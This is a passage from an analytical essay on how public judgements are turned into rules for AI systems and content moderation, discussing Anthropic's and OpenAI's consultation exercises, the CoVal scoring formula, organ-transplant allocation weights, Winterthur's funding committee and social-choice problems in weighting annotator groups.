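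The change of format may be part of the reason. The old constitution was a list of separate principles, which is what Polis produces. The new one explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways, because Anthropic now thinks a model needs to understand the reasons for its instructions to apply them well in new situations. A thousand people can't easily write an essay by voting on single sentences. But they could have voted on its trade-offs or commented on a draft as the experts did.

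Anthropic still asks people for their views. In March 2026 it published a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. That is about eighty times as many people as it asked in 2023, but they did not vote on principles.

### OpenAI's study of its Model Spec

OpenAI's rules for its models are in a long document called the Model Spec. To compare it with public opinion, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that participants ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, from best to worst, and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec. Staff had selected the prompts, and AI models had written the responses.

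OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average agreement of 80% could mean that everyone agrees with the ranker four times in five, or that four-fifths of people always agree with it and the rest never do. In the second case, the Model Spec would consistently override a minority's views. Some of the agreement could also come from the ranker's earlier training on human preferences, which OpenAI notes probably influences how it reads the rules.

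Next, OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' views. In one approach, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked them against participants' written explanations. For example, the researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated approach had missed.

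OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, without the participants. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The more fundamental a rule was, the less likely the company was to change it. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it lists this as a limitation.

The review had some good reasons to depart from participants' preferences. People who judge one response at a time can't see that a permissive rule might allow political manipulation on a massive scale. But the company decided whether this risk was real and whether it outweighed what participants wanted, and it has a commercial interest in both decisions.

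The study focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research, so it gives little guidance for cases where the choice of rule matters. OpenAI suggests that future work could lead to several sets of default behaviour for people with different values, though comment moderation would still need a single rule.

### A fourth root that nobody voted for

The participants in OpenAI's study also rated criteria for a good response. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these ratings into a scoring system. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria, such as presenting arguments on both sides, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has only its writer's rating.

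A response earns points for every criterion it meets, and its total is then divided by the highest total possible. Each criterion is worth

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives criteria with more raters more weight, but the extra weight grows very slowly. Suppose one participant writes a criterion and rates it +10, while 16 people rate another criterion and give it an average of +5. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the second criterion is worth 5 × 2 = 10, exactly as much as the first. Other rules would have given quite different results:

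| Rule | One author, +10 | Sixteen people, average +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating alone | 10 | 5 |
| Mean × fourth root of raters (CoVal) | 10 | 10 |
| Mean × square root of raters | 10 | 20 |
| Sum of all ratings | 10 | 80 |

The lone author wins two to one under the first rule and loses eight to one under the last. No participant chose the exponent of one quarter or knew that it would affect how much their ratings counted.

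Because the formula uses a fourth root, having more raters adds little weight to a criterion. About 17 people took part for each prompt on average, and the fourth root of 17 is 2.03. Even if all 17 rate a criterion, their average must be above 4.9 for it to outweigh one rated +10 by its writer alone. People who write a criterion probably care about it and rate it highly, so the formula favours participants who write criteria over those who only rate them.

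This approach has some merit. A criterion written by a participant has only one rating because OpenAI designed the study that way, not because other people rejected it. Adding up the ratings would have given participants' own ideas almost no weight. A better solution would be to have a second group rate the written criteria too, which would make the exponent matter much less.

Averaging also hides disagreement, and no choice of exponent can fix that. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, the mean is zero and the criterion counts for nothing, just as it would if all 16 people were indifferent to it.

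Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version of the list, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt and leaves out any that conflict. Language models did much of the selection, with human review. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion for avoiding religious commentary and another for including Islamic context. Neither made the short list, so its readers wouldn't know that people had disagreed about including religion.

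Deciding whether criteria conflict also takes judgement. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the short list, a response should keep a neutral tone without personal opinions, and also state that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It is hard to see how a response could fully do both.

The choice of formula may matter less for real responses than for the worked example. Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new responses to 140 prompts, with 982 people. The full and short versions put pairs of responses in the same order about 90% of the time, although they count the criteria quite differently. For both versions, a person preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the crowd's overall order for about three pairs in four. The researchers calculated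 that overall order by averaging each response's position in people's rankings, which is the Borda rule, so the test itself depended on a choice of aggregation rule.

### Consultation without power

Critics have long complained that projects like these ask for people's views without giving them any control. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 80 papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of their authors. They distinguish between consulting people, including them in discussion of fixed options, collaborating with them on new options, and letting them own the project, which means they help shape the process as well as the result.

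Most of the 80 projects only consulted people. All of them took advice on the user interface, but only eight let participants influence technical choices such as the type of model, its training objective or its decision thresholds. None of the projects had participants discuss early on how the participation itself should work. The researchers who ran these projects often wanted to do more but lacked the time or money, or had managers with other priorities. One thought full participation was impossible because participants would have to come to the office and help make every decision.

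By this standard, the Anthropic exercise went a little beyond consultation because people could put their own statements to a vote. OpenAI's participants could write criteria, but nobody else voted on them. Neither group could change the scoring method or the cut-off, or make the company use the result. Delgado and colleagues don't insist that every project give participants ownership, and that would be a strange demand to make of a research experiment. The criticism is stronger when a company cites such an exercise as evidence that the public has shaped its products.

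Abiri bases the objection on authority. Anthropic has openly explained what it wants from Claude, but publishing a document doesn't make the company accountable to the people the document affects. Abiri wants public institutions to decide what principles AI models follow, and thinks the 2023 experiment showed that public participation is feasible and can improve a model.

He is right that openness and authority are different things. The experiment is weaker support for the rest of his case, since it found only a small improvement on one kind of test. Moving the decision to a public institution also wouldn't remove the choices that staff made. If a parliament asked a million people to propose principles, its officials would still have to remove the nonsense, merge the duplicates and choose a cut-off. But those officials would answer to elected politicians, and people could challenge their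 choices through politics or the courts.

The companies' best reply is that they have published the data. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project released the anonymised votes and the code that processed them. OpenAI released its participants' ratings, and Hitzig and colleagues say that no single method of combining them is correct and that they hope others will find better ones. Anyone who dislikes the fourth root can replace it with a sum and see which model ranks first. By contrast, outsiders didn't even know who Perspective's annotators were.

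Outsiders can use the data to check the companies' choices, but only within limits. Nobody recorded participants' race in the 2023 data, so outsiders can't use it to work out what would have happened if Black participants had been guaranteed a share of the influence. Recalculating a score also doesn't produce a new model, and Anthropic doubts that its team could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. An outsider who finds a fairer rule has no way to make a company adopt it.

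### Putting the rule to the participants

The organisers of a future exercise could ask people about the aggregation rule as well as the principles. The votes from 2023 are public, so organisers could apply several rules to them and show new participants which statements pass under one rule but fail under another. Participants could then choose a rule before voting on their own statements, because if they chose afterwards, many would back whichever rule favoured the statements they liked.

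Participants could also decide what happens to a statement that divides the groups. In 2023 such statements were dropped. Participants might prefer to discuss them further or, where possible, to let each user choose.

Even the exponent in CoVal's formula can be put to people as an ordinary question. If one person gives a criterion 10 out of 10, how many people would have to give another criterion 5 for the two to count equally? If the answer is *k*, the exponent *a* must satisfy 5*k*^*a* = 10, so *a* = log 2 / log *k*.

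| Participant's answer | Exponent | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 1 | Sum of all ratings |
| 4 people | 1/2 | Mean × square root of raters |
| 16 people | 1/4 | CoVal's formula |
| No number is enough | 0 | Mean rating alone |

Many people would probably think sixteen is a lot. They might change their minds on learning that the lone rating is for a criterion nobody else had seen, so organisers should explain that before asking. People would still give different answers, and organisers would need a way to combine those too, such as taking the median or using a formal method for voting on rules.

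A few examples wouldn't be enough for participants to judge a rule. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) points out that people use a decision rule repeatedly, so a fixed rule can keep favoring some viewpoints and overriding others. A rule that looks fair on each of five examples could produce losses for the same group in most of a thousand disputes. Participants should therefore also see totals, such as how often each opinion group got its way.

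These totals could also give participants some power over the result. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the people affected by an AI system could set minimum requirements for approving its use. Participants might require, for example, that no opinion group lose more than two-thirds of the disputes, and then check the trained model against that limit before its release. Unless the company had promised in advance to respect their verdict, or had a legal duty to do so, it could release a model they had rejected.

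## How public judgements can be turned into a rule

A company can keep a promise to follow an assembly's decision only if its engineers can implement it. An assembly on label aggregation could give them numbers, such as a weight of three for each of group B's labels, or principles, such as "count every annotator equally". Its members could also say what should happen to particular comments and leave the engineers to find a rule that fits.

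Public bodies have the most experience with numbers. Some of it comes from allocating organs for transplant, where a small change in a weight can determine who gets a lung.

### Weights for donated organs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for who gets donated organs in the United States. It used to sort patients into classes, for example by urgency, blood type and distance from the donor. In 2018 its board decided to give each patient a score instead, under a system called continuous distribution. Patients earn points for several attributes, and each attribute's weight limits how much it can add to the total.

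Doctors can use data to estimate how long a patient will live without a transplant. According to Messick (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, how much that estimate should count against another patient's years of waiting is a question of values that clinical evidence can't settle. The transplant network therefore ran online exercises, open to anyone, to ask what people thought.

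Participants compared two kinds of patient at a time, such as a child and someone who had once donated an organ. They said who should come first if everything else was equal, and by how much. In the kidney exercise, they used a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). A method called the analytic hierarchy process then converted the answers into weights.

Suppose someone thinks urgency matters three times as much as being a child, and being a child twice as much as waiting time. To be consistent, they should say urgency matters six times as much as waiting time. The weights for urgency, being a child and waiting time would then be in the ratio 6:2:1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. People are seldom that consistent. If they say four times instead of six, the method produces compromise weights of 62%, 24% and 14%.

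Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that the kidney exercise had 431 participants. Professionals at transplant hospitals made up 65% of them, patients 10%, and the general public and others only 1%. Larkin therefore reports the results both with every participant counting equally and with each of six groups counting equally. When groups count equally, about four members of the public have as much influence as about 280 hospital professionals. Each of their answers counts about 70 times as much, so one careless participant could noticeably change the result, even though equal weight for groups sounds fairer.

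The groups' priorities varied, but on average they gave the highest priority to an urgent patient who can't have dialysis and the lowest to a patient very near the donor. Four days after the exercise opened, staff reworded the description of the nearby patient to make clear that the alternative was a very long flight. By then, some participants had presumably answered a slightly different question.

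Messick notes that patients and caregivers set different priorities from transplant hospital professionals in the 2023 liver exercise. The 2024 heart exercise, with 702 responses, produced much more agreement. The table gives its weights for patients and caregivers, the general public and hospital professionals, but leaves out the 102 responses from professionals in organ procurement and laboratories.

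| Who should get priority | Patients and caregivers (138) | General public (66) | Hospital professionals (396) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A highly urgent patient | 37.5% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| A child | 22.4% | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| A prior living donor | 13.8% | 14.9% | 13.8% |
| A patient who is biologically hard to match | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| A patient likely to do well afterwards | 6.7% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
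| A patient who has waited a long time | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| A very nearby patient | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

All five groups ranked the attributes in the same order, and no two groups differed by more than 2.7 percentage points on any attribute. How the network balances the groups therefore hardly matters.

But the network's heart committee, not the public, sets the final weights. Some of the results surprised its members, who had expected good outcomes and long waits to get more weight. They also suggested that nearness might need a somewhat higher weight for the new system to make allocation more efficient.

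The committee's concern was reasonable, because a weight alone doesn't show how a score will rank patients. If all the patients waiting for a heart are equally urgent, a 37% weight on urgency doesn't affect their ranking, and the attributes with small weights determine it. The result also depends on how each attribute is converted into points, but participants in the public exercises chose only the weights. For kidneys and pancreases, committees recommend how many points a patient 100 miles away should get compared with one 1,000 miles away, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network.

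The heart committee planned to work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on software that searches for weights with good predicted results. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, concludes from the work on lungs, kidneys, pancreases and livers that this kind of search made weights less a statement of values and more a setting to adjust. Patients may get better outcomes as a result, but people who thought they were setting priorities were supplying a starting point for the search.

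### What happened to the lung score

Only lungs are allocated by such a score so far, so the weights from the kidney, liver and heart exercises have not yet determined who gets an organ. The lung score took effect in March 2023. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists its original weights: 25% for survival on the waiting list, 25% for survival after the transplant, 25% for children and prior living donors, 15% for patients who are biologically hard to match, and 10% for efficiency, which mostly means a short distance.

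In October 2025 HRSA reported that more organs had gone to patients outside the official order since the lung score took effect. The next month the network's board voted to raise the weight on efficiency to 15% and cut each of the other weights by one eighteenth, so a weight of 25% became 23.6%.

That looks like a small adjustment, but it can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose a distant patient has 2 points for efficiency and 40 for everything else, and a nearby patient has 8 and 33. The distant patient leads by 42 to 41. If the efficiency points grow by half and the others shrink by one eighteenth, the nearby patient leads by 43.2 to 40.8. (The network also changed how it converts distance into points, so real scores would differ.)

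The board used an emergency procedure, with public comment to follow within six months (OPTN, 2026). The new weights were in effect by May (HRSA, 2026), but the public could comment until July 3. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) had objected in February, in a letter that 17 other patient groups supported. The foundation said the network's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and that modelling predicted more deaths among hard-to-match patients. HRSA expects the change to shorten the distance lungs travel and simplify allocation, but says it won't completely stop out-of-order allocation.

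Participants in the kidney and heart exercises had ranked nearness last. They might have answered differently about lungs, which is a good reason to ask about lungs before changing the weights. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency also told the network in 2025 to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with out-of-order allocation.

An assembly that sets a weight for one group's labels could lose control of it, so it should also say who may change the weight later, on what evidence, and whether they have to consult anyone first.

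### Five proposals and one weight

Members will propose different weights, and somebody has to combine them. Suppose five members propose that a label from group B should count 1, 1, 1.5, 3 and 10 times as much as one from group A. The median is 1.5 and the mean is 3.3.

Two of the eight A's and both B's call the ten-annotator comment toxic. If the staff use the median of the members' proposals, the toxic share is 5/11, or 0.45, and the verdict is "not toxic". If they use the mean, the share is 8.6/14.6, or 0.59, and the verdict is "toxic". The staff's choice of average therefore decides the verdict, even though the members have already made their proposals.

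A member can shift the mean a lot by making an extreme proposal. If the member who said 10 had said 3, the mean would be 1.9 and the comment would stay up. A member who wants a weight of 3 therefore has a reason to say 10. That exaggeration wouldn't change the median, which stays at 1.5 whether the highest proposal is 3 or 1,000.

The mean also depends on the units. If there are eight A's and two B's, members could express the same five opinions as group B's share of influence: 20%, 20%, 27%, 43% and 71%. These shares average 36%, which corresponds to a weight of about 2.3.

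| How staff combine the proposals | Weight for each B label | Toxic share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, in either unit | 1.5 | 0.45 | Not toxic |
| Mean of the shares | 2.3 | 0.52 | Toxic |
| Mean of the weights | 3.3 | 0.59 | Toxic |

The median is the safer choice for a single number, but it doesn't reflect how far the other members are from the middle. Two of the five wanted at least triple weight for B, and the result would be the same if they had wanted a weight of 1.6. The median gives the same result as the majority of the assembly, since three members' own weights would also leave this comment up.

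Medians are also awkward to use when members set several weights that have to add up to 100%. Suppose three members divide the total among three groups as 60-30-10, 10-60-30 and 30-10-60. The median for each group is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%. Staff would have to rescale them, and then a change to one weight would affect the others too.

### Residents who set the numbers in their own formula

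In Winterthur, Switzerland, residents chosen by lot have set some of the numbers in a formula and then accepted the results. Since 2021, the city's Kultur Komitee has distributed about 400,000 Swiss francs a year from a private foundation to local cultural projects. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how the 2025 committee set the numbers and applied the formula.

The organisers invited 250 residents, of whom 42 agreed to join and 38 stayed. Members received 500 francs each. Over a day and a half in November 2024, they agreed on eight aims for the funding, such as arousing curiosity, bringing people together and supporting newcomers to the cultural scene. Each member then divided 15 points among the aims online. Curiosity received 19% of the weight and tradition 6%.

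Members also chose how much of the budget should follow these shared aims and how much their individual votes. The year before, the committee had distributed half of the money by vote and half by discussion, and some members weren't sure whether to support their own favourites or judge on behalf of the city. In 2025, members' proposals for the share that should follow the aims ranged from 20% to 80%. The mean was 49.5% and the median 50%, so either one led to an even split.

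The formula builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter the same amount of virtual money. A project gets funding only if its supporters can cover its cost with the money they have left, and they then pay for it. People who have already funded their favourites have less to spend on the next project. This gives a minority with a shared favourite a good chance of funding it, whereas a simple count of votes can leave them with nothing.

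Winterthur's version gave virtual money to the aims as well as to the members. With a budget of 380,000 francs and 36 members present, each member was allotted about 5,300 francs and the aim of curiosity was allotted about 36,000. In the morning, small groups discussed how well the projects served each aim and gave the projects points. In the afternoon, each member distributed 20 points of their own.

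The committee funded 43 of 121 proposals. If it had funded the projects with the most points until the money ran out, it would have funded 35 using only the individual votes, or 33 using only the groups' points. Yang and Scheurer also report that the chosen projects served the eight aims better overall, scoring 86 compared with 71 and 68.5 for the two alternatives. The score adds up the projects' contributions, so funding more projects tends to raise it, which makes the comparison less impressive.

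Each project had a "receipt" showing members how much of its cost came from individuals and how much from each aim. Members could also move sliders to see what a different split would have funded. Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their say in the selection. Yang helped design the process and Scheurer works for the foundation that ran it, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

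Some members changed how they voted because of the formula. One stopped giving points to projects that already had strong support from the groups, and another gave up on personal favourites. This tactical voting doesn't seem to have troubled the committee, but it means the points don't always show what people liked best.

The committee's members set the weights and the split, but researchers and organisers designed the method. An assembly on labels could have the same role if engineers offered it a jury formula with adjustable seats. It could also ask for receipts. If B held half the seats for the ten-annotator comment, a receipt would show a toxic share of 0.625, with 0.5 from B and 0.125 from A. A commenter could then see why the site removed a comment that most annotators found harmless.

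### Principles that don't add up to a rule

Many people have firm views about fairness but no opinion on whether a weight should be 2 or 3. They might find it easier to agree on principles, if these are more precise than the usual calls for AI to be fair and transparent.

The axioms of social choice theory are precise principles. Marie Christin Schmidtlein and Ulle Endriss (2023) proposed voting by axioms, a procedure in which an ordered list of axioms replaces a chosen rule. For each set of votes, the first axiom on the list that leaves only one possible result determines the outcome.

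For labels, the first axiom on the list might be "if all annotators agree, follow them". This settles the unanimous comments, and the disputed ones go on to the next axiom. The last axiom has to settle all the comments that remain, as "follow the majority" does when there are no ties.

The procedure can lead to a rule that satisfies none of the principles behind it, as Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, show with an abstract example. It is easy to translate into comments. Suppose a site can publish a comment, hold it for a moderator, or remove it. An assembly adopts two principles for rude jokes and insults:

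- Open debate: publish rude jokes, and never remove insults.
- Protection: remove insults, and never publish rude jokes.

The assembly ranks open debate first. That principle requires publishing rude jokes. For insults, it allows either publishing or holding, so the procedure moves on to protection, which requires removing them. The site therefore breaks both principles, because it publishes rude jokes, which protection rules out, and removes insults, which open debate rules out.

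The assembly could try to resolve this conflict by using the protection principle to choose only among the options that the open debate principle allows. In this case, protection would rule out both of those options, so the assembly would need a third principle. Members are unlikely to notice such a conflict unless someone applies their principles to examples before they vote.

Abramowitz and Mattei call the underlying problem the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. People can use an axiom to work out a rule, follow that rule, and still make decisions that violate the axiom. The paradox comes from principles about the rule itself, such as "count every annotator equally on every comment". It doesn't arise if every principle concerns only the labels and what happens to the comment, because each decision then obeys at least the principle used to settle it.

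Suppose a site uses majority vote for most comments but gives group B half the seats when a comment is about B. If a member who believes in equal counting asks about a comment on football, the site could answer that majority vote decided it. That would be true but misleading, because the site does not count everyone equally on every comment. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception, since the answer implies something false about how other comments would be decided. An honest answer would describe the whole rule, including the exception.

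Some principles conflict. "Give every annotator the same weight" and "give group B half the influence" can both be followed only if B makes up half of the annotators. A principle can also be too broad to determine a rule, as equal weight fits both majority vote and ordinary soft targets. Principles are probably most useful for ruling out options, with numbers or examples used to choose among the rest.

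### Finding a rule that fits people's verdicts

Members could instead judge individual comments, and engineers could look for a rule that gives the same answers. The WeBuildAI project used a similar approach to distribute donated food. This method suits people who know what they want to happen to a comment but can't say which weight would achieve it.

Each verdict narrows down the possible weights. Suppose eight A's and two B's label every comment, and the site removes a comment when its toxic share is above one half. The assembly decides three cases:

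| Who calls the comment toxic | The assembly's verdict | Weight for each B label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 A's and both B's | Remove | More than 2 |
| 1 A and both B's | Remove | More than 3 |
| Only the two B's | Leave up | No more than 4 |

A weight of 3.5 fits all three verdicts, and nobody had to propose it.

Suppose the assembly also wants to remove a comment that six of the eight A's but neither B call toxic. With weight *w*, the comment's toxic share is 6/(8 + 2*w*). This is above one half only if *w* is less than 2, so no weight fits all four verdicts.

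The assembly's verdicts all fit a rule that removes a comment if either a simple majority or a half-and-half jury calls it toxic, so none of them need be a mistake. But an engineer looking only for a weight might dismiss one verdict as an error and report that the best weight matches three out of four. Members should see which of their verdicts a proposed rule contradicts, and be able to ask for a different type of rule.

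The organ exercises had a similar weakness. They had people compare patients who were alike in every other respect, and then assumed that the attributes add up. One participant in Larkin's report objected that the priority for urgent patients should depend on other factors, including how long they could expect to live, which no fixed weight for urgency can express.

When members disagree about a comment, someone has to combine their verdicts. If every member judges comments by a weight they have in mind, taking the majority's verdict on each comment gives the same results as using the median weight. But if members have different types of rule in mind, the majority's verdicts may not fit any simple rule.

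### Choosing a rule for choosing the rule

Whether an assembly gives its judgements as numbers, principles or verdicts, it needs a rule to settle its own disagreements, and members may disagree about that rule too.

Suppose nine members choose between majority vote (M), soft targets (S) and reweighting in favour of group B (R). Four rank them M, S, R. Three rank them R, S, M, and two rank them S, R, M.

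| How the assembly decides | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first choices | M 4, R 3, S 2 | M |
| Instant runoff: drop the last-placed option and transfer its votes | S drops out, then R beats M by 5 to 4 | R |
| Borda: 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second | S 11, M 8, R 8 | S |
| Pairwise majority: compare two options at a time | S beats M by 5 to 4 and R by 6 to 3 | S |

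Any of the three options can win, depending on the procedure. If members first vote on the procedure, they need a procedure for that vote, and so on without end.

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if the people who use it would not vote to replace it. They assume that people judge voting rules by the decisions they expect those rules to produce. Some societies have no self-stable rule if they use the same rule for ordinary decisions and for changing the rule. A stable combination always exists if the two rules can differ, as when a constitution is harder to amend than a law.

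Majority vote fails this test in the nine-member assembly, because five members would replace it with soft targets. The test can't be applied to soft targets, because they turn the members' first choices into 44% M, 33% R and 22% S, which isn't a decision, so a rule that works well for training a model may be no use for running an assembly.

Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only a dictatorship will always be selected when it is used to choose among rules, whatever people's preferences are. Koray assumes that people care only about the results a rule produces. Members who value counting everyone equally for its own sake might keep a rule that does so, even when another would give them results they prefer.

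In *How to Reach Legitimate Decisions When the Procedure Is Controversial* (2005), Franz Dietrich proposes a way for a group to decide without choosing a single rule. As Abramowitz and Mattei describe it, each member names a rule, and the group takes whichever decision most of those rules would produce. Suppose the nine members name their first choices, the two who want soft targets also want a removal threshold of 0.3, and the three who want reweighting would count each B label four times.

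| Who calls the comment toxic | M (4 members) | S (2 members) | R (3 members) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A's and both B's | Leave up | Remove | Remove | Remove, 5 to 4 |
| 4 A's and neither B | Leave up | Remove | Leave up | Leave up, 7 to 2 |
| 6 A's and neither B | Remove | Remove | Leave up | Remove, 6 to 3 |

A majority supports each of these three decisions, although nobody named a rule that gives all three. This is attractive if members care only that a comment gets the treatment their own rule would give it, which Abramowitz and Mattei say Dietrich's proposal assumes. It would not satisfy a member who objects on principle to counting annotators unequally, because the site as a whole does so. The proposal also doesn't completely escape the regress, since someone has to decide that the majority of members' rules should prevail.

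Real assemblies usually stop the regress by having a person or body set the procedure beforehand. This works if members accept that person's or body's authority, and if whoever sets the procedure doesn't know how members will vote. An organiser who knew the nine rankings could get any result by choosing the procedure.

For a short list of options, pairwise votes are a sensible default. British Columbia's assembly compared two new voting systems and then compared the winner with the existing one. In the nine-member example, S beats both of the others, so it would win whichever pair came first. The organisers should say in advance what happens if no option beats all the others. They could also count the ballots in several ways. If every method gives the same winner, members have little reason to argue about the method. If the winners differ, another round of discussion would be worthwhile before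 the final vote.

### Getting the losing side to accept the result

Even if the nine members settle on soft targets, seven of them will not get their first choice. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing about other people's experiences increases this willingness.

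The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour and the use of race and gender in hiring. Afterwards, the software always told participants that the decision had gone against them.

The researchers varied two things. About half of the participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart of other participants, placed by how much an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the chart had to open the profiles of three people with different views, where they could read and hear extracts from their interviews.

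The chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77, both large effects. Participants also said they were more willing to go along with the result, but that effect was smaller (0.34) and less certain. The chart seems to have helped people accept a loss, even though their support for the policies themselves didn't measurably change.

The interview made people feel 0.51 standard deviations more heard, but it didn't clearly increase trust. It also seems to have weakened the chart's effect, since the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. If so, members of an assembly who have spent months on a proposal may find losing harder to accept than ordinary users do.

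The experiment can't show which part of the chart helped. People without it saw little more than a statement that the majority had decided otherwise, so a written summary of the arguments might have worked nearly as well. Several participants wanted reasons, and one complained that "because the majority of people supported this" was not a reason. The decisions also had no consequences, whereas people who lose a vote on moderation may have their comments removed.

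The result can also be read as worrying, because participants trusted the process more even though their votes had no effect on the outcome. The researchers had fixed every outcome in advance and selected the profiles in the chart so that average support matched that outcome. A company could use similar software to make people content with a rule it had already chosen. Higher trust is therefore poor evidence that a process was fair, and an assembly should want independent checks on how staff counted its votes.

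### When the right option is missing

Some people whose preferred option loses object to how the choice was set up. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, one participant wanted checkboxes to mark which parts of a proposal should go ahead, and others wanted a chance to revise proposals.

Participants in the kidney exercise had the same complaint. When asked whether an urgent patient or a prior living donor should come first, one suggested offering the kidney to the donor, who could then choose to wait for the next one. Another suggestion, in response to the questions about distance, was to fix the transport. On a scale from 1 to 9, these practical suggestions look the same as indifference or a mild preference.

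*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices* makes this objection to participation through individual preferences in general, with software that assigns students to schools as its example. Parents can rank the schools on a list, but they can't use the ranking to demand better schools. The paper accepts preferences as a useful signal but argues that relying on them can hold back social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part.

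The objection applies strongly to labels. A member who ranks majority vote, soft targets and reweighting may want none of these options. The member may think that the instructions to annotators are wrong, that the developer should recruit more people from group B, or that a moderator should read every disputed comment. No method of counting the rankings can reveal these views, because the ballot didn't cover them.

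An open list also means that engineers have to work out what each new option would do, and members have less time to compare the options. Winterthur's committee handled this fairly well by writing its own aims first and setting numbers afterwards. An assembly on labels could likewise collect proposals in its first sessions, have engineers test the workable ones on real comments, and vote only after seeing the results.

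The final ballot should still include "none of these", with an explanation of what happens if members choose it. If the company's existing rule would stay in place, members who dislike that rule have to accept one of the other options. The company has a reason to offer good options if moderators would instead decide disputed comments until the assembly has a better proposal.

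## Whether a majority would give minorities fair weight

Group B gets extra weight so that group A doesn't win every dispute, but group A also holds the majority in an assembly that mirrors the population. If group B makes up 10% of the population, it has 16 members in a representative assembly of 160. Even if all 16 vote for extra weight, the proposal needs support from at least 65 of the 144 members from group A, or 45%, to pass. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, describes a similar problem for countries around the world that are designing constitutions, which is how to make sure that government hears its minorities.

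Majorities can be generous to minorities. In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, the mostly White moderators gave non-White people extra jury seats. But the platform was fictional, so the moderators gave up nothing by doing so.

### Three reasons that lead to different weights

Members may want to change B's weight for different reasons, and the reason affects what weight they choose. Suppose a site is setting up a harassment filter with the usual eight A annotators and two B annotators, and 10% of its users are B's.

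Some members may want every user to have an equal say. B's are a tenth of the users but a fifth of the annotators, so each B label would have to count 0.44 times as much as an A label to bring their share of the influence down to 10%. Equal say gives a minority more influence only when its share of the annotators is smaller than its share of the users.

Other members may want people to have more say when a decision affects them more. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that power should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much the available options affect their interests. They see equal votes as the special case in which everyone's stakes are about the same. If the filter matters six times as much to the average B as to the average A, B's share of the influence should be

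(0.1 × 6) / (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.4

which requires a weight of about 2.7 for each B label.

A third possible aim is to protect B from losing repeatedly. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that strict majority rule can conflict with political equality when the same minority keeps losing, so equality sometimes requires formally unequal procedures. Under this aim, the right weight depends on how many A's side with B in each dispute. Suppose that both B's call 100 comments toxic and most A's disagree. No A agrees with B on 40 of the comments, one agrees on 30, two agree on 20 and three agree on 10. Under majority vote, B loses all 100 disputes. At a weight of 2.5 it wins 30, and just above 3 it wins 60. If the assembly wants no group to lose more than two-thirds of its disputes, the weight must be above 3.

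| Reason | What the assembly must find out or decide | Weight for each B label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal say for each user | B's share of the users (10%) | 0.44 |
| More say for those most affected | How much more the filter matters to B's (six times) | 2.7 |
| Protection from repeated defeat | The largest share of disputes a group should lose (two-thirds) | Just over 3 |

If two A's and both B's call a comment toxic, the comment stays up at a weight of 0.44 and comes down at the other two weights. An assembly should therefore discuss its reasons before it discusses numbers.

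### Measuring who is most affected

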